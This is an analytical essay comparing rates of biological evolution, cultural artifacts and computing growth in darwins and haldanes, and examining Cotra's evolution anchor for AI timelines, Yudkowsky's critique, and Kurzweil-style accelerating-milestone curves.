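Moravec's ten-million-fold figure compares 65 years of computing with 570 million years of brain growth. Palaeontologists have known since the 1980s that comparisons across such different spans are misleading, because the rate they calculate for an evolving animal depends on the interval between the two observations. Evolution appears much slower when measured over a few million years than over a few years. Comparing computing with animal evolution over equal intervals removes most, but not all, of the difference between their rates.

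### Darwins and haldanes

In 1949 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a unit for rates of evolution, the darwin. A trait that grows or shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.718) in a million years changes at one darwin. If a trait measures x₁ at first and x₂ after an interval of Δt million years,

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt.

The darwin uses logarithms to measure proportional change, so mouse and elephant lineages that both grow by 10% in the same time have the same rate. Haldane found that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins over intervals of 5 to 14 million years. At that rate, a trait takes about 17 million years to double.

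Haldane also suggested counting time in generations, and judging a change by how much the members of a population normally differ from one another. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich later combined these two ideas in a second unit, the haldane:

rate in haldanes = (change in the average / standard deviation) / number of generations.

The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically are from the average. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, gives the example of his students, who were on average about a centimetre taller than his own generation. On a logarithmic scale, the difference is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the rate over this one generation is 0.1 haldanes.

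At 25 years per generation, the same change is a rate of 200 darwins, or 5,000 times the rate for horses. Better food may explain the extra centimetre, and Gingerich does not claim that it was evolution. Growth could not continue at this rate for long, because after 10,000 years people would be more than 12 metres tall.

### Why evolution looks slower over longer intervals

Short-term changes often reverse. If a finch population's beaks deepen by 2% in a dry year and return to their old depth in the wet year that follows, the rate is about 20,000 darwins over the first year and zero over both years. Long pauses also lower the rate, because the interval keeps growing while the trait stays the same.

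In 1983 Gingerich showed that measured rates of evolution fall steadily as the measurement interval gets longer. He later simulated three simple cases to explain what the fall could mean. In each, a trait moves by 0.1 standard deviations every generation.

- If every step goes in the same direction, the rate is the same over any interval.
- If each step goes in a random direction, the net change grows with the square root of time, so the rate falls as 1/√t.
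- If every step reverses the one before, the trait goes nowhere and the rate falls as 1/t.

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the three cases give lines with slopes of 0, −0.5 and −1.

Gingerich tested this on the geneticist D. S. Falconer's experiment, which bred laboratory mice for 23 generations. The slope was −0.24 for lines selected for large size, −0.15 for lines selected for small size, and −0.84 for unselected lines. Mice under steady selection in one direction therefore changed at nearly the same rate over any interval, while the size of the unselected mice mostly went up and down. Computing has developed much more like the selected mice.

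For a large sample of wild animal fossils, Gingerich found a slope of −1.02, almost exactly what a trait with no net change would give. Bell (2010), in *Fluctuating selection*, calls this the Gingerich rule and notes that it holds for up to ten million generations. According to Hansen (2024), in *Three modes of evolution?*, changes in fossil series are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. They begin to accumulate only over much longer spans, roughly as random steps would.

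Bell thinks the main reason is that natural selection is often strong but keeps changing direction as weather, predators and diseases change. Gingerich points to limits on the forms a body can take. The smallest living mammal, a three-gram shrew, and the largest, the blue whale, differ by about 100 standard deviations in the logarithm of body weight. Random steps of 0.1 standard deviations per generation would spread mammals across that range in about 65,000 generations, less than 1% of the time they have had to evolve. On either account, evolution can be fast but rarely continues in one direction for long.

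Human brains are a partial exception. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined measurements of 233 skulls covering 3.19 million years and found a long-term growth rate of 0.416 darwins. But brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew for half a million years, was stable again for 800,000 years and then grew until near the end of the last ice age.

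The geologist Peter Sadler described the same effect in sediments in 1981. A flood can leave ten centimetres of mud in a day, and a century at that rate would produce a layer more than three kilometres thick. Real layers are far thinner because long records include times when nothing settled and times when erosion removed earlier deposits.

### Gould's objection and the problem of noise

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould replied to Gingerich in 1984 that the smooth curve of falling rates was "a psychological and mathematical artifact". As Millien (2007) explains in *Spurious or Island Effect?*, the mathematical problem is that a rate has time in its denominator. Plotting it against time tends to produce a downward slope regardless of how the animals evolved.

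Researchers' choices of what to measure can add to the effect. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) point out in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* that over short periods, biologists study cases where they expect to see change. Over long periods, they study only things that are still similar enough to compare, such as two dinosaurs, but not a dinosaur and a tree.

Their main argument is about measurement error, which is no smaller over a short interval than over a long one. Suppose that a bone has not changed at all, but an error makes the second measurement 1% larger than the first. If the two measurements are a year apart, the error alone gives a rate of 10,000 darwins. If they are a million years apart, it gives 0.01. O'Meara and Beaulieu therefore fitted the formula

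measured rate = h/t + mt + b

to five data sets, on subjects from body size to extinction. The term h/t stands for error spread over time, while mt + b stands for a true rate that is constant or changes steadily. In all five, the error term accounted for much of the measured rate over short intervals.

They then shuffled the data, so that a change in water fleas over one summer might be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. For body size, a curve fitted to the shuffled data still explained 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9% for a curve fitted to the real data.

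This shows that a falling curve is very weak evidence about how evolution works, but it does not show that noise is the cause. If a population really fluctuates around a fixed size, its changes are also unrelated to the time elapsed, so shuffling them would make just as little difference. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, simulated such populations without measurement error and got a slope of −1 over long periods.

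De Lisle and Svensson consider falling rates nearly inevitable. On logarithmic scales,

slope of rate against time = slope of change against time − 1,

so rates can rise with the interval only if change accelerates. The pattern even appears in changes within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish, where evolution from one generation to the next cannot be the cause. They report that differences in time spans alone explain over 99% of the variation between six data sets in how rate and time are related, though this drops to 39% without the data on body size. They recommend looking directly at how much change accumulates over time.

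Nobody can fairly compare a rate of change in computing measured over 50 years with a rate measured over 3 million years, whether reversals, pauses or errors lower the long-term rates.

Comparisons over equal intervals avoid most of the problem. In *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals*, Millien (2006) fitted separate lines to rates for island and mainland mammals and compared them at the same intervals. Island mammals evolved up to 3.1 times as fast as mainland mammals, but the difference was not significant over intervals longer than 45,000 years. When critics raised the problem of ratios, Millien replied that it affects the slopes of the lines and gives no reason to expect a gap between them. O'Meara and Beaulieu also think methods using equal intervals should be largely safe from the errors they describe.

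### Perreault's comparison of artifacts and animals

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, used fitted lines to test the common belief that culture evolves faster than biology. He collected 573 rates of change in human artifacts from the archaeological literature, such as changes in the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the width of clay pipe stems. He compared these with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals, leaving out laboratory experiments and animals in settings that people had disturbed.

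The raw averages were surprisingly close, at 4,709 darwins for artifacts and 3,187 for animals. But the two datasets covered different intervals, and in both, rates fell as the interval grew. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each dataset on logarithmic scales. The slopes were about −0.79 for animals and −0.60 for artifacts.

The lines meet at an interval of about a month, over which both artifacts and animals typically change by 1%. Over one year, animals change at 14,707 darwins and artifacts at 21,989, only 1.5 times as fast. Over a thousand years, animals change at 61 darwins and artifacts at 349, almost six times as fast. In that time, a typical animal measurement changes by about 6% and a typical artifact measurement by 42%.

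In Perreault's study, culture has the advantage in speed mostly because changes in artifacts reverse or stall less than changes in animals, so more of them accumulate. Perreault also measured time in generations, counting 20 years as one human generation, and found that artifacts changed faster than animals over every interval.

The study probably understates how fast culture can change, because Perreault tried to use only cases where the population stayed the same. When artifacts change very quickly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the people changed their habits or other people replaced them. The animal rates for short intervals may be too high, since some could reflect individual animals responding to their surroundings rather than genetic change. Perreault leaves open whether the results extend to social institutions or the performance of modern information technology.

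### Computing in darwins

Perreault did not convert computing growth to darwins, but his lines make a rough calculation possible. A quantity that doubles every two years, as the speed of computers did for decades, grows at

ln 2 / 0.000002 = 347,000 darwins.

Human brains roughly tripled in size over 3 million years, a rate of ln 3 / 3, or 0.37 darwins. On these figures, computing grew almost a million times as fast. Using other dates changes the ratio only a little. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) says the tripling took four million years, which raises the ratio to about 1.3 million.

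Comparing equal intervals gives very different results. The rates for 50 years come from Perreault's fitted lines.

| Interval | Animals (darwins) | Artifacts (darwins) | Computing (darwins) | Computing ÷ animals | Computing ÷ artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 347,000 | 24 | 16 |
| 50 years | 660 | 2,100 | 347,000 | 525 | 165 |

The ratio between the rates of change in computers and brains falls from nearly a million to about 525 when both rates are measured over 50 years. The remaining factor of 1,800 comes mostly from measuring brains over a much longer span than computers.

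Even the factor of 24 over one year is uncertain. The typical yearly change measured in animals is 1.5%, and a measurement error of 1% would account for most of it. In that case, animals change more slowly than measured, and computing's lead is larger. The same error would hardly affect the figure for computing, which grows by 41% a year.

Some animals and artifacts have changed about as fast as computing, at least briefly. The highest animal rate in Perreault's data is 298,000 darwins, equivalent to doubling every 2.3 years, which is also how fast the memory of large computers grew in Moravec's series. The highest artifact rate is 615,000 darwins, for iron and steel arrowheads in Saskatchewan. The arrowheads would have doubled in length every 14 months at that rate, so it could not have lasted long.

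Computing stands out mainly for how long it has kept growing in one direction. Over 50 years, a typical animal measurement changes by about 3% and a typical artifact measurement by 11%, while a quantity that doubles every two years grows 34-million-fold.

Training compute shows how much the length of the record matters. It has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, a rate of 1.6 million darwins, which is nearly five times the rate in the table. But the record is only about six years long, and animals change at around 3,500 darwins when measured over six years. Training compute has therefore grown about 450 times as fast as animals change, a slightly lower ratio than for ordinary computing over 50 years.

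Brain growth gives a similar result over short intervals. Gingerich estimates that hominin brain size changed by about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, more than 1,000 times the long-term rate. This short-term rate is about 600 darwins, and computing's rate is a little under 600 times as high.

This estimate is less certain than the long-term rate, because nobody has measured the brains of successive generations of early humans. Gingerich inferred it from skulls that were usually thousands of years apart, and ordinary differences between individuals could inflate it. Brain size also did not keep changing in one direction, and Gorné and Díaz (2017), in *A novel meta‐analytical approach to improve systematic review of rates and patterns*, report the criticism that his method recovers the short-term rate accurately only for traits that do.

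The million-fold ratio is still correct as a comparison of how long the changes took. Evolution did take about three million years to triple the human brain, and correcting for the measurement interval doesn't shorten that time. But using the ratio to compare speeds assumes that computing could keep up its rate for three million years, or 1.5 million doublings. If computing instead grew for 50 years and then stopped for good, its rate measured over three million years would be 5.8 darwins, only about 16 times that of the human brain. This comparison of speeds therefore already assumes the fourth premise of the digital time argument, that the fast rate will last.

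### Lengths, volumes and useful traits

A rate in darwins depends on whether the trait is a length, an area or a volume. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its volume grows eightfold, so its volume changes at three times as many darwins as its length. Millien used only lengths for this reason. Perreault also used only lengths, but Gingerich's long-term figure of 0.416 darwins is for brain size, which is a volume. Dividing it by three gives 0.14, while Perreault's line for animals gives 0.10 over the same interval. By this measure, the human brain grew only a little faster than animals typically evolve over so long a span.

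The same problem applies to chips. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years because each one takes up half the area, the width of a transistor changes at only 173,000 darwins. Using widths instead of counts would halve the ratio over 50 years, to about 260.

Haldanes avoid this difficulty, since a trait's standard deviation changes with its dimension in the same way. But they don't work for computers. Chips don't reproduce, so any choice of generation is arbitrary. Manufacturers also try to make every chip of a given model the same, and dividing by a standard deviation close to zero would give an enormous, meaningless rate.

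The choice of trait affects the persistence of change as well as its speed. An arrowhead that is too long breaks or flies badly, so its length tends to stay near a useful size, but buyers nearly always want more computing power. The distance weapons travel, from thrown spears to missiles, might show much more persistent change than arrowhead length does. Some of computing's lead over Perreault's artifacts therefore comes from comparing the performance of computers with the size of artifacts.

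Measuring brain size and chip capacity in the same unit does not make them the same trait. The darwin is a unit of proportional growth rate, so it can be applied to anything that grows. A savings account that pays 3% interest grows at about 30,000 darwins, some 80,000 times as fast as the human brain did, so a high rate in darwins does not imply growing intelligence. Darwins help with the problem of unequal intervals, but they do not support the third premise, that the two changes are of the same kind.

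### The "Anthropocene equation"

Comparisons between people and geological forces have the same weakness. In 2017 Owen Gaffney and Will Steffen proposed an "Anthropocene equation" that expresses the Earth system's rate of change as a function of human activity alone. They argued that natural influences had become close to zero by comparison. In their main example, given in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Formally describing the Anthropocene* (2017), natural forces lowered the Earth's temperature by 0.01 °C per century over the past 7,000 years, while human activity raised it by 1.7 °C per century over the most recent 45 years, which is 170 times as fast.

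In *Mathematics and the Anthropocene equation*, Heijungs, Boersema and Huppes (2017) agree that human influence has become exceptionally large, but object that the equation's variables are undefined. The "Earth system", for example, is not a measurable quantity. They also point out that the figure of 170 does not come from the equation.

The figure comes almost entirely from the difference in intervals. Cooling at 0.01 °C per century for 7,000 years adds up to 0.7 °C, and warming at 1.7 °C per century for 45 years adds up to just under 0.8 °C. The changes are about the same size, but the cooling took 156 times as long. It is still remarkable that people reversed 7,000 years of cooling in less than a lifetime. However, the ratio does not show that temperatures never changed as quickly during those 7,000 years, because faster changes in both directions would have cancelled out.

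Kemp, Eichenseer and Kiessling (2015), in *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record*, measured this effect using 194 temperature changes from the past 476 million years. They found that rates measured over intervals ten times as long are about eight times lower. By that rule, the difference in intervals alone would produce a ratio of about 90, so recent warming would be only about twice as fast as the rule predicts.

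That correction is probably too large. Most of the 194 changes are local, and local temperatures vary more than the global average. Kemp and colleagues also collected the most marked changes in each record, whereas the 0.01 °C figure describes a slow background trend. The correction does not cast doubt on the cause of recent warming, for which there is separate evidence. A fairer test would compare the recent 45 years with every other 45-year stretch of the past 7,000 years, using global averages throughout.

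## Measuring evolution in computation instead of years

Comparing evolution and computing in years leaves out how much work each does in a year. An alternative is to compare the number of operations evolution used to produce human intelligence with the number used to train an AI model. The best-known estimate is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six guesses, the evolution anchor, was the total computation done by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

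### Worms, operations and seconds

The total is the number of animals alive at one time, multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of evolution in seconds. Cotra took the nematode, a tiny roundworm, as the typical animal. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, and she used 10^21. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed 10,000 arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second for each worm. Animals with neurons go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. The total is therefore

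10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations.

Cotra later gives the period as about a billion years, which would raise the total to about 3 × 10^41, a trivial difference in an estimate this rough.

An estimate about human intelligence can be based on worms because they are so numerous that larger brains add little to the total computation. Humans did not exist for nearly all of evolution, and even seven billion of them perform slightly less computation than the worms. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which gives 7 × 10^24 for seven billion people, compared with 10^25 for the worms.

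A bigger problem is that nearly all the worms in the count belong to a branch that did not lead to humans, which makes the estimate generous. The last common ancestor of humans and nematodes lived at least 560 million years ago, according to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012).

Other methods give totals from slightly lower to much higher. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* starts from the energy available to animals and assumes they turned it into computation as efficiently as people do, which gives upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 operations.

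Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron for a second takes from about one operation to ten billion, depending on the level of detail. They calculated that replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer doing 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second, although their inputs seem to give 10^34 at the low end. Over a year, 10^34 to 10^44 operations a second adds up to between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations. Most of that range reflects uncertainty about how much of a neuron's detail matters. The worms in Cotra's estimate have about 300 neurons each, which works out to about 33 operations per neuron per second, near the low end of the range for simulating a neuron.

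### Twenty years of growth, if growth continues

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. By Cotra's figures, the worms did that much every 50 seconds. Evolution used 2 × 10^14 times as many operations as Grok 4's training. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate closing the gap takes

ln(2 × 10^14) / ln 5 = 20.5 years,

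which would be around 2046. The table shows what happens if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand either way. Its last column assumes that spending stops growing and that only the price of computing improves, with the operations a dollar buys doubling every 1.7 years.

| Evolution's operations | Multiple of Grok 4's training | Years at fivefold growth | Years from cheaper chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
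| 10^38 | 2 × 10^11 | 16 | 64 |
| 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | 20 | 81 |
| 10^44 | 2 × 10^17 | 25 | 98 |

If computation grows fivefold a year, a thousandfold error in the estimate moves the date by only about four years. The date depends far more on whether that growth continues. At late-2025 chip prices, a computer able to do 10^41 operations in a year would cost about $2 × 10^22, more than 100 million times the world's annual economic output, so chips would have to become vastly cheaper before developers could build one.

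The largest training runs may also be growing more slowly, though companies rarely publish the figures. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers put a lot of their computing into experiments to find better training methods, and that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Evolution performed far more computation per second than any machine does now, even though it looks extremely slow when measured in years. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI (2026) has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second. The worms in Cotra's estimate together did more than 6,000 times as many operations per second as the whole data centre. The data centre would need about two trillion years to perform 10^41 operations, roughly 150 times the age of the universe.

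A process can progress far more slowly than another in years despite using far more computation. AI has improved faster than animals did because each operation achieved more, thanks to gradient descent and training on human writing, not because it performed more operations. Fast hardware alone therefore does not explain the difference in pace that the digital time argument relies on.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

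Nature supplied the environment in which animals evolved, but anyone repeating the process on a computer would have to simulate food, predators and weather as well as brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the count of evolution's computation leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection much further. Selection acts on whole organisms, so the essay argues against counting what neurons do while ignoring the heart or the surroundings. It proposes simulating every atom at one operation per second, with 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, and a factor of a million for other life and the environment. The essay gives a total of 10^70 operations, but over 10^16 seconds these inputs multiply to 10^60. Even the smaller total is infeasible,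 because at the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit per operation, it would take the Sun's entire output for more than 200,000 years.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that evolving intelligence requires such a realistic environment. AI programs already learn in simple games and in worlds made of mathematical symbols, and an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Evolving robots in the real world would remove the need to simulate an environment, but the process would run in real time and might take millions of years.

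This is a good reply if the question is what engineers will need. Language models, for example, learn mostly from stored text, which takes very little computation to supply. But it does not make 10^41 a strict upper bound, because repeating evolution would take more computation than that if the environment needed any detail. Cotra acknowledged other possible omissions, including the forerunners of neurons and the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals. She partly allowed for them by not lowering her estimate to account for ways engineers could improve on evolution.

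### Selection for other things

Those improvements could be very large, because most natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of it went into contests between parasites and immune systems. Larger brains also use more energy and can delay maturity, so selection often worked against them. Cotra adds that a wild population's size depends on what its surroundings can support, which may be far more animals than an efficient search would need.

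Nobody knows how much computation engineers could save compared with evolution. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 10 would leave 10^31 operations, which training runs would reach about six years after Grok 4 if their computation grew fivefold each year. Saving 25 would leave fewer operations than AI researchers were using over a decade ago.

Existing systems suggest that training can require much less computation than evolution did to produce similar abilities. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, trained with about 10^23 operations, fewer than evolution performed in one second. Cotra writes that if AlphaStar's training had been only as efficient as natural selection, it should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Grok 4, which can write computer programs, used the equivalent of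 50 seconds of evolution. Both systems had help from records of human play or writing, but engineers can also use such records to train future systems.

### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the existence of people does not show that evolution's 10^41 operations would be enough to produce intelligence again. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in a million planets with life, everyone who asked how hard it was would live on one of those planets. Engineers copying evolution might then need about a million attempts, or 10^47 operations, which adds nearly nine years at fivefold annual growth. In their extreme case, intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, and no achievable amount of computing would be enough.

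Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. There would be far more such observers if intelligence evolved easily, so easy evolution becomes overwhelmingly likely. But under the same assumption, anyone who thinks there might be infinitely many such observers must become certain that there are, which many find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Every observer finds that evolution produced intelligence, so that fact alone is not evidence of how hard it was.

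Intelligence in other animals is better evidence than human intelligence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because humans could have existed to ask the question even if no other animal were clever. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses separately evolved good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of humans. Evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is therefore probably not extraordinarily hard. This evidence doesn't show how hard it was to evolve the first nervous systems, or to get from clever animals to humans.

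The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Shulman and Bostrom use a model by the physicist Brandon Carter, extended by Robin Hanson, in which a step is "hard" if it would typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance of finishing them all within time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that succeed by time t is then

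(t/T)^n.

People appeared after about 80% of the Earth's habitable period, with perhaps 1.1 billion years left. If evolving intelligent life takes seven hard steps, 21% (0.8^7) of the planets that produce it would do so at least that early in their habitable periods. With 100 hard steps, only about two in ten billion would. So there were probably few hard steps, and at most one since the human and chimpanzee lines split. The model limits only the number of hard steps, so a single step could still have been extremely unlikely.

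Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not defeat it. That seems right for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is the period Cotra's estimate covers.

### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues through imaginary conversations that biological quantities can't help predict when human-level AI will arrive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to appear as soon as computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. In his view, the date depends on the available hardware, on what researchers know, and on how much hardware AI requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first on a graph.

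In a conversation set around 2006, someone calculates that evolution used about 10^43 operations and concludes that AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that this figure was predictably too high as an estimate of what AI would need. He argues that repeating evolution is what people would do if they had no idea how to design a mind, and that researchers were bound to find a method that needed less computation.

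In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits. An upper bound is supposed to be too high, so Yudkowsky's point about the 10^43 figure is much weaker against an upper bound than against a best guess. Yudkowsky's objection still matters in practice, because an upper bound 2 × 10^14 times higher than the largest known training run rules out very few of the dates that anyone is arguing about.

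### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

Cotra did not use the evolution anchor as her best guess either. She gave each of her six anchors a weight and left 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them were too low. Three of the anchors were based on neural networks somewhat larger than a human brain and differed in how long a network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance.

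| Anchor | Typical estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Information in the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

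These estimates assumed the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then projected how fast algorithms, chips and budgets would improve. The resulting forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Using the evolution anchor alone, the chance reached 50% in about 2090.

Cotra moved her median date to about 2040 in 2022, and even that now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, attributes most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, mainly based on one study of image recognition, and had said she had researched this part of the model least. They actually became about three times as efficient each year. Including growth in computing, she had expected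 a 3.6-fold yearly improvement, but the actual figure was 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 700 over six years. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

Yudkowsky seems to have been right that 2050 was too late, but he expected researchers to find a fundamentally different method. By early 2026 none had appeared, and most progress had come from improving and enlarging the kind of system Cotra described.

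The evolution anchor has almost no effect on the forecast. Removing every anchor except the one based on a neural network that learns over hours or days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low estimates roughly cancel out. An error in the growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in the estimate of evolution's computation, which enters the calculation only once.

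## Putting evolution, history and computing on one accelerating curve

Premise 3 of the digital time argument requires a quantity that evolution and engineering share, and premise 4 requires a reason to expect fast growth to last. A stronger claim would supply both, namely that life, human culture and computing are stages of a single acceleration that began billions of years ago. On this view, AI has arrived roughly when the long-term trend would lead us to expect it. *The Singularity in Big History* offers this as one explanation of today's rapid change, which would then continue "a very long-term trend throughout Big History". Big history treats the universe, the Earth, life and humanity as one story. The evidence is mostly lists of important events, which are spaced more closely towards the present.

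The best-known illustration of how milestones crowd toward the present is the "cosmic calendar" in the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1977 book *The Dragons of Eden*, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, each day of the calendar covers 38 million years and each second covers 437 years. The Earth forms in early September, and the dinosaurs die out early on 30 December. Farming begins 27 seconds before midnight on 31 December, and electronic computers appear in the last fifth of a second.

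The calendar is a good way to picture scale, but it does not show that change has sped up. Its last minute looks crowded partly because people know and care a great deal about the past 26,000 years.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that evolution speeds up because each stage produces more capable methods that help create the next. The first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* evolved in hundreds of thousands. By AD 1000, a fundamental change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of evolution that took over from biology when the pace became too fast for DNA. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, but he expects another to replace it and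 continue the acceleration.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the rate doubles smoothly, progress over T years is

progress = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1) years,

which gives 14,800 years for a century. Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches only at its end gives about 20,000. The same shortcut gives his forecast that a century's worth of progress would take 25 years, which would make it complete about now. The smooth calculation gives 30.

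The rate of progress cannot have been doubling every decade for long. If it had been doubling since AD 1000, progress would have been 2^100, or about 10^30, times slower then than in 2000, and the Middle Ages would have seen almost none. Kurzweil partly allows for this by saying that the acceleration is itself accelerating.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted milestones on a chart with two logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows how long passed before the next one. The points lie close to a straight line from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. He set 2045 as the date of the "singularity", when change would become too fast for unaided people to follow.

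### Equations with a singular date

An exponential curve never reaches infinity, however steep it gets. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, pointed out that Kurzweil's chart shows a different kind of growth, a hyperbola:

rate of major events = C / (t* − t).

Here t is the year, C is a constant and t* is the singular date, when the rate would become infinite. The rate doubles whenever the time left until t* halves. If C is 2, major events happen once every billion years when t* is 2 billion years away, and once a century when it is 200 years away.

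The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had already analysed the rate of events in this way, using his own list of "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Korotayev fitted the equation to Panov's list and to 27 milestones that Kurzweil had taken from the physicist Theodore Modis. He compared the results with a 1960 study by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, which had found that world population followed a hyperbola.

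| Data | Fitted by | C | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panov's list | Panov | – | 2004 |
| Panov's list | Korotayev | 1.89 | 2027 |
| Modis's milestones | Korotayev | 2.05 | 2029 |
| World population, AD 1–1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues | in people, not events | 13 November 2026 |

Panov and Korotayev used the same list of events but got values of t* 23 years apart. Moving t* by 23 years makes almost no difference to the predicted rate millions of years ago, so the date depends almost entirely on the last few events. Panov's last two events are in 1950 and 1991. Multiplying the 41 years between them by Korotayev's C and adding the result to 1950 gives 2027, the same date Korotayev got from the whole list.

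The population equation has already failed. It gives 215 billion people for the start of 2026, about 26 times the actual number. Korotayev, the most thorough defender of these equations, notes that population began to fall below the hyperbola in the early 1970s. He also does not expect the rate of major events to become infinite. He thinks the singular date roughly marks when acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, and so rejects the future that Kurzweil drew from the same data.

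### A straight line from any list

The main objection to milestone charts is that almost any list of events produces the same line. Each event in the following table is about a tenth as old as the one before it.

| Event | Years ago | Years until the next event |
|---|---|---|
| Early multicellular algae | 1 billion | 900 million |
| Flowering plants spread | 100 million | 90 million |
| Apes live in Africa, Europe and Asia | 10 million | 9 million |
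| Early humans use fire | 1 million | 900,000 |
| People bury their dead | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Farming takes hold in the Near East | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Movable type in China | 1,000 | 900 |
| John Logie Baird demonstrates television | 100 | 90 |
| AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | 10 | – |

The gap between each event and the next is 90% of the earlier event's age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Korotayev's equation also fits them exactly, with C = 1.11 and the singularity dated to the present. Someone who applied the same rule in 1926 would have dated the singularity to 1926.

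The list shows only that its compiler chose more closely spaced events from the recent past. It leaves out the first animals, the first land plants and the first dinosaurs, which all appeared between 1 billion and 100 million years ago. Adding them would break the line, as would adding the printing press and the steam engine to the past thousand years. A compiler can restore the line by adding events at both ends.

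The constant C also depends on how the person compiling the list spaces the events. If each event happened 1/r as long ago as the one before it, C = r / (r − 1). When r is 2, C is also 2, which is close to both of Korotayev's results.

Events do not have to be evenly spaced to produce a very good fit. Every event on a list happened before the present, so the gap between one event and the next cannot exceed the earlier event's age. If the gaps vary at random between 20% and 95% of that age, on a list covering nine powers of ten, a straight line still explains about 99.5% of the variation in the logarithms. Korotayev was impressed that his equations explained 99.9%, but much of that agreement comes from how the chart is built. Long gaps also come with long measurement intervals, which lower measured rates for the reasons given earlier.

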